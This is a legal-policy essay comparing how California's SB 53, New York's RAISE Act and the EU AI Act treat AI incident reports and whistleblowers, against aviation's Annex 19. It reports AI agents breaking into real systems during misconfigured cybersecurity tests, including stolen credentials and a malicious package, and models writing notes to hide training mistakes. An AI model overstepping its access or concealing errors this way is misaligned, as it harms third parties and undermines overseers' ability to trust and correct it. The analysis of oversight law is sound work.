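
For AI, it works best when a system harms an organisation that keeps its own records. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed for four nonprofits against leading AI companies, lists several possible examples, including AI agents trying to hack a university's digital library and gaining unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database. The victims' server logs may well prove the intrusion, but they are much less likely to show why the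 agent did it, which safeguards failed or whether the developer had seen the same behaviour before.

The developer's own logs might answer those questions. A court could in principle order the developer to produce them, because a bar on using the incident report need not cover the underlying records. But a claimant may not know what to ask for, and the logs may no longer exist. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that companies that fear litigation may deliberately keep less documentation. This is also a problem for advocates of openness, because the prospect of disclosure gives companies a reason to keep fewer records. A legal duty to keep the logs would help more than access to reports alone.

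Copying Annex 19's definition of safety data into an AI law could make the facts underlying an incident report as hard to obtain as the report itself. The annex defines safety data as facts collected to maintain or improve safety, and an AI developer could say that it monitors its agents for exactly that purpose. It could then argue that its raw logs were protected. A legislature could avoid this by expressly excluding original logs from protection.

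The patients in the hospital example would still need to prove what the company knew six months before the failure, and the logs from the day of the failure would show only what the agent did. Test logs might contain the earlier failure without showing whether anyone had noticed it. The patients could question the engineers under oath, but the engineers might not remember. The reply largely fails when the dispute is over what the company knew, because the report can then be the underlying evidence.

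*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends mandatory disclosure of severe AI incidents alongside a voluntary, anonymised database modelled on aviation's. This would make the worst failures public without exposing every near miss. But if the developer had reported the earlier test failure only to the anonymised database, the patients might still be unable to prove that it knew of the problem.

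### Whether candour is already being penalised

Nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. They want a court order to stop the companies from developing more advanced models, arguing that their conduct violates California's law against unfair business practices. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) describes the case as one of several attempts by states and private groups to change AI companies' behaviour through the courts while the Trump administration declines to regulate on a large scale. Florida, for instance, has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Litigation is serving some of the functions that a licensing authority serves in aviation, so withholding incident reports from courts would do more harm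 than it would in aviation.

The plaintiffs also use the companies' own warnings against them. The Platkin LLP complaint quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman saying in 2015 that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei putting the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25%. An executive who reads the complaint might say less in future, and a supporter of protecting incident reports could cite this as proof that candour is dangerous.

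The executives' public statements are only indirect evidence. They were about what AI might do, whereas incident reports are confidential accounts of what a system did, and rules like those in Annex 19 would not have covered them. The fact that a lawsuit was filed does not show that the court will hold the statements against the companies. The executives may also have had other reasons to speak, such as influencing policy or attracting staff.

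One of the quoted warnings comes from Anthropic's filing with the US securities regulator that same week. The company told prospective investors that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the entire insurance industry could cover. Securities law requires companies to disclose material risks before selling shares to the public. Anthropic gave this warning even though its opponents could quote it, which is some evidence that a legal duty can get companies to disclose risks frankly without a promise to keep their statements out of court.

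## How AI laws treat incident reports and whistleblowers

California requires AI developers to report some serious incidents and fines those that don't, but gives them no assurance about how courts may use the reports. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The act applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and some duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) overlaps with Appendix 3 mainly in keeping reports from the public, and contains little about their use by courts and regulators.

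### Which uses are barred

SB 53 restricts only one of the uses that Appendix 3 bars, which is disclosure to the public. Section 22757.13 exempts incident reports from the California Public Records Act, the state's freedom-of-information law. It also exempts employees' reports and developers' assessments of the risks of using their own models internally. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, must send the legislature and governor an annual summary of anonymised and aggregated information. Appendix 3 allows public disclosure in much the same form.

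Nothing else in the Act stops anyone from using a report in a lawsuit, a prosecution or a penalty case. Section 5(c) provides that the Act's duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law", so a person injured by an AI system can sue as before and ask for the report. According to a California Senate press release from Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, the law creates no new liability for harm caused by AI. The injured person's claim would therefore have to rest on ordinary law, such as negligence.

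An exemption from public records requests limits what people can demand from a government office, but it does not normally stop a court from ordering a company to produce its own copy of the same document. The Office of Emergency Services might resist a subpoena by invoking California's general privilege for official information received in confidence, and a judge would then weigh secrecy against the interests of justice. That privilege belongs to the public body, so a claimant would probably do better to seek the document from the developer.

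The two sets of rules also keep reports secret for different reasons. Annex 19 protects them because people might otherwise stop reporting. California's legislature justified its exemption by saying that disclosure could "threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". It did not mention that disclosure might discourage candid reporting, presumably because it expected developers to report to avoid a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

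### Whether companies and individuals are protected

Annex 19 protects people as well as organisations, whereas SB 53's confidentiality rules mostly protect the company. Before passing a report to another part of government, officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The annual summary must leave out anything that would compromise any of these four interests. But no provision stops an employer from disciplining the engineer whose mistake an incident report describes.

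A report must include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A company could supply all of this without naming anyone or explaining why an engineer made a mistake. Aviation rules protect reports in order to obtain that kind of explanation.

SB 53 also does not prevent a company's own incident report from being used against it. The Attorney General can seek penalties from a large developer that fails to follow its published safety framework, and a truthful incident report might be good evidence of that failure. Under Appendix 3, a regulator would need an exception before using a voluntary report this way.

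### Whether mandatory reports are covered

Annex 19 protects voluntary reports more strongly than mandatory ones, and California comes close to doing the reverse. A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. These compulsory reports are exempt from records requests. A near miss that a company volunteers usually won't be, because the exemption covers only critical safety incidents, which the Act defines as:

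- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model causing death or injury;
- a frontier model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

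A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as carrying out an unsupervised cyberattack or evading human control. Only the deception category can include an event that harmed nobody, so California gives near-miss reports the least protection, even though the argument for protecting them is strongest.

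In November 2026, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations that include expanding incident reporting, though these are not yet law. A wider definition of a reportable incident would exempt more reports from records requests but would not, by itself, further restrict courts' use of them.

### Who decides exceptions

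SB 53 has no competent authority in Annex 19's sense, because it has few protections to lift. The Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services may send reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies without asking a court. The risks they must consider do not include the effect on future reporting. The Attorney General is also the only official who can sue for penalties, so the office that enforces the Act may also hold the reports, which NASA's role in aviation reporting was designed to avoid.

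In a private lawsuit, a judge would use the ordinary rules of evidence to decide whether to order disclosure of an incident report. The judge could limit who sees the report, but SB 53 has no test for weighing a claimant's need for it against the harm disclosure would do to reporting. A California judge could tell an AI company, as the judge in the Lexington case told Comair, that any protection from disclosure should come from legislators or the regulator.

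### New York, the European Union and Congress

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that the act's final version adopts California's definition of such an incident. Developers will therefore not have to report most of the near misses that California's law also leaves out.

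The EU's AI Act covers more kinds of harm. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, including serious harm to health, property or the environment and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days otherwise. The definition mainly covers harm that has already happened and leaves out near misses. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents without undue delay.

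Article 78 of the AI Act requires regulators to keep what they learn confidential, in particular to protect trade secrets, investigations and public security. This duty covers mandatory reports, which is more than Annex 19 requires, but it does not override obligations to provide information under national criminal law. Article 73 reports go to the national authorities that enforce the Act, and Article 78 does not stop them from acting against the company that filed one. The European Commission issued draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025, but it is unconfirmed whether the guidance has been finalised. Guidance can explain what counts as a serious incident, but it cannot add a restriction on how reports are used if the Act has none. When the EU drafted the AI Act, it already had such restrictions for aviation in Regulation 376/2014 that it could have used as a model.

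The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in September 2026, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. It is unconfirmed whether any of the bills introduced in Congress in 2026, or the final text of the RAISE Act, would keep incident reports out of court.

### Why whistleblowers need a different protection

A pilot who reports setting the wrong altitude wants others to learn from the mistake and hopes nothing else will happen. Someone who tells a regulator that their employer is hiding dangerous test results usually wants the regulator to act against the employer. Annex 19's bar on using reports against organisations could defeat that purpose. Whistleblowers mainly worry about being sacked or sued for speaking, and restricting how their reports are used does little to prevent that. They need protection from retaliation, and often a promise to keep their name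 confidential.

California also depends on whistleblowers to enforce SB 53. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy group's critique, points out that the law has no systematic way to check whether companies comply. Enforcement relies on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions. A tip that the Attorney General could not use against the company would do almost nothing to help enforce the law.

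SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to fix the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The list of recipients does not include the press or the Office of Emergency Services, although the Office receives incident reports from companies and the public.

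Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. An employee who sues has to show that their protected disclosure contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate, independent reasons. When an employee asks for an emergency order, such as one blocking a dismissal, the court must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees. SB 53 thus takes account of people's willingness to speak up, but only in retaliation cases.

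Most of the criticism concerns who the law leaves out. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility, and a California Legislature analysis lists the removal of contractors among the changes. Employees outside the covered group can still rely on an older state law that protects reports of legal violations. Neither law protects someone outside the safety team who reports a serious danger that breaks no law. Bullock and Arnold, of the Institute for Law & AI, argued that whistleblowers should have protection in this situation.

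The EU protects a wider group of people, but for a narrower range of reports. Since August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has applied the EU Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The directive protects contractors and people working for suppliers as well as employees, and authorities must follow up reports and normally give feedback within three months. But workers must have reasonable grounds to believe that they are reporting a breach of the law, so a report of a danger that doesn't appear to break the law may not be protected.

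In the US, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. As introduced, it would protect employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal law, security lapses, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI. That would fill much of the gap in California's law. The bill's progress since May 2025 is unconfirmed. Like the other two laws, it would limit what an employer may do to the whistleblower but leave authorities free to act on the report.

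### An engineer's report about a misconfigured test

Some whistleblowers caused the mistake they report. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, a model had to find hidden information on a network that was supposed to be simulated. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access.

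Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributed the incidents to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that built the tests. One model took credentials and got into a database at a real company whose web domain matched the name of its fictional target. Another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. Anthropic found these cases by searching 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed a similar break-in. Neither of the two victims Anthropic had reached by then had noticed anything.

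Anthropic did not blame any one person, but suppose, for illustration, that one of its engineers had left the connection open. She notices in May, closes it on the machines she knows about and sends the state a voluntary report. Other machines stay connected, and in June a model uses one of them to break into a company. The company later sues Anthropic and asks for her report.

If the state had applied Appendix 3 to AI, Anthropic could use the report to fix the remaining machines or to send her for more training. It could not use the report to dismiss her unless the competent authority granted an exception. The bar on use in civil proceedings would cover the company's request, and a court would have to consider the exceptions.

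Leaving a connection open looks like an ordinary mistake, unless there is evidence that the person who did it ignored a warning. But the model's break-in would probably be a crime if a person had done it deliberately. Appendix 3 was written for human conduct, and it is unclear whether a model's actions could count as "criminal activity". If they did, reports of models hacking real systems could lose protection even if the staff had been careful. A state that borrowed the exception for AI would need to specify in the text whether it covers a model's actions.

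The company has a better argument under the exception for the administration of justice. The transcripts can show how the model got in, but the report may be the only proof that anyone at Anthropic knew in May that test machines could reach the internet. The court would still have to weigh the need for that proof against the risk that releasing the report would discourage other engineers from speaking up. Release seems more justified here than for the passenger with the sprained wrist, because the dispute depends on what Anthropic knew.

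The first obstacle under SB 53 is its definition of a critical safety incident, because what happened appears to fit none of the four categories. Nobody died or was physically injured, the damage was far from catastrophic, and Anthropic found no attempt by the models to conceal what they had done. The Act's exclusion for tests does not apply, because it covers only tests designed to elicit deception and these were tests of hacking.

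In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) examined 18 publicly documented incidents involving AI agents and concluded that nearly all appear to fall outside SB 53's definition, though they left the final legal question to others. The closest case may be the OpenAI models that wrote themselves instructions to hide mistakes during training, but someone would still have to show that this materially increased catastrophic risk. Mission Local reports that an official from the state's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing that OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The Attorney General is investigating that incident anyway.

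Anthropic would therefore probably have had no duty to report, and SB 53 would probably not exempt the engineer's report from records requests, though another exemption might apply. The company suing Anthropic could seek the report through the ordinary court process, and the Attorney General could use it too.

It is harder to say whether the engineer would keep her job. Her work on safety tests might make her a covered employee, but a few misconfigured machines might not count as a catastrophic risk. Her case would be stronger if Anthropic's published safety framework had promised to isolate such tests, because failing to follow the framework violates the Act. She would also have to send the report to someone the Act lists, such as the Attorney General, or rely on the older whistleblower law.

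Even then, the law would protect her from punishment for reporting, but not for the mistake itself. Anthropic could argue that it would have disciplined anyone who left the connection open. She could reply that this reason was not "independent" of her report if the company learned of the mistake from it. SB 53 does not resolve this, and a court could reasonably rule for either side. If she worked for Irregular instead, SB 53 would not protect her, because she would not be a frontier developer's employee.

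Her account might also prove incomplete. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By September, it had concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. A report written in May would probably have blamed only the open connection, and in court it could make her look more responsible than she was. Anthropic said that its July review followed a "blameless postmortem culture", which might have let her keep her job, but SB 53 would not have required the company to take that approach.
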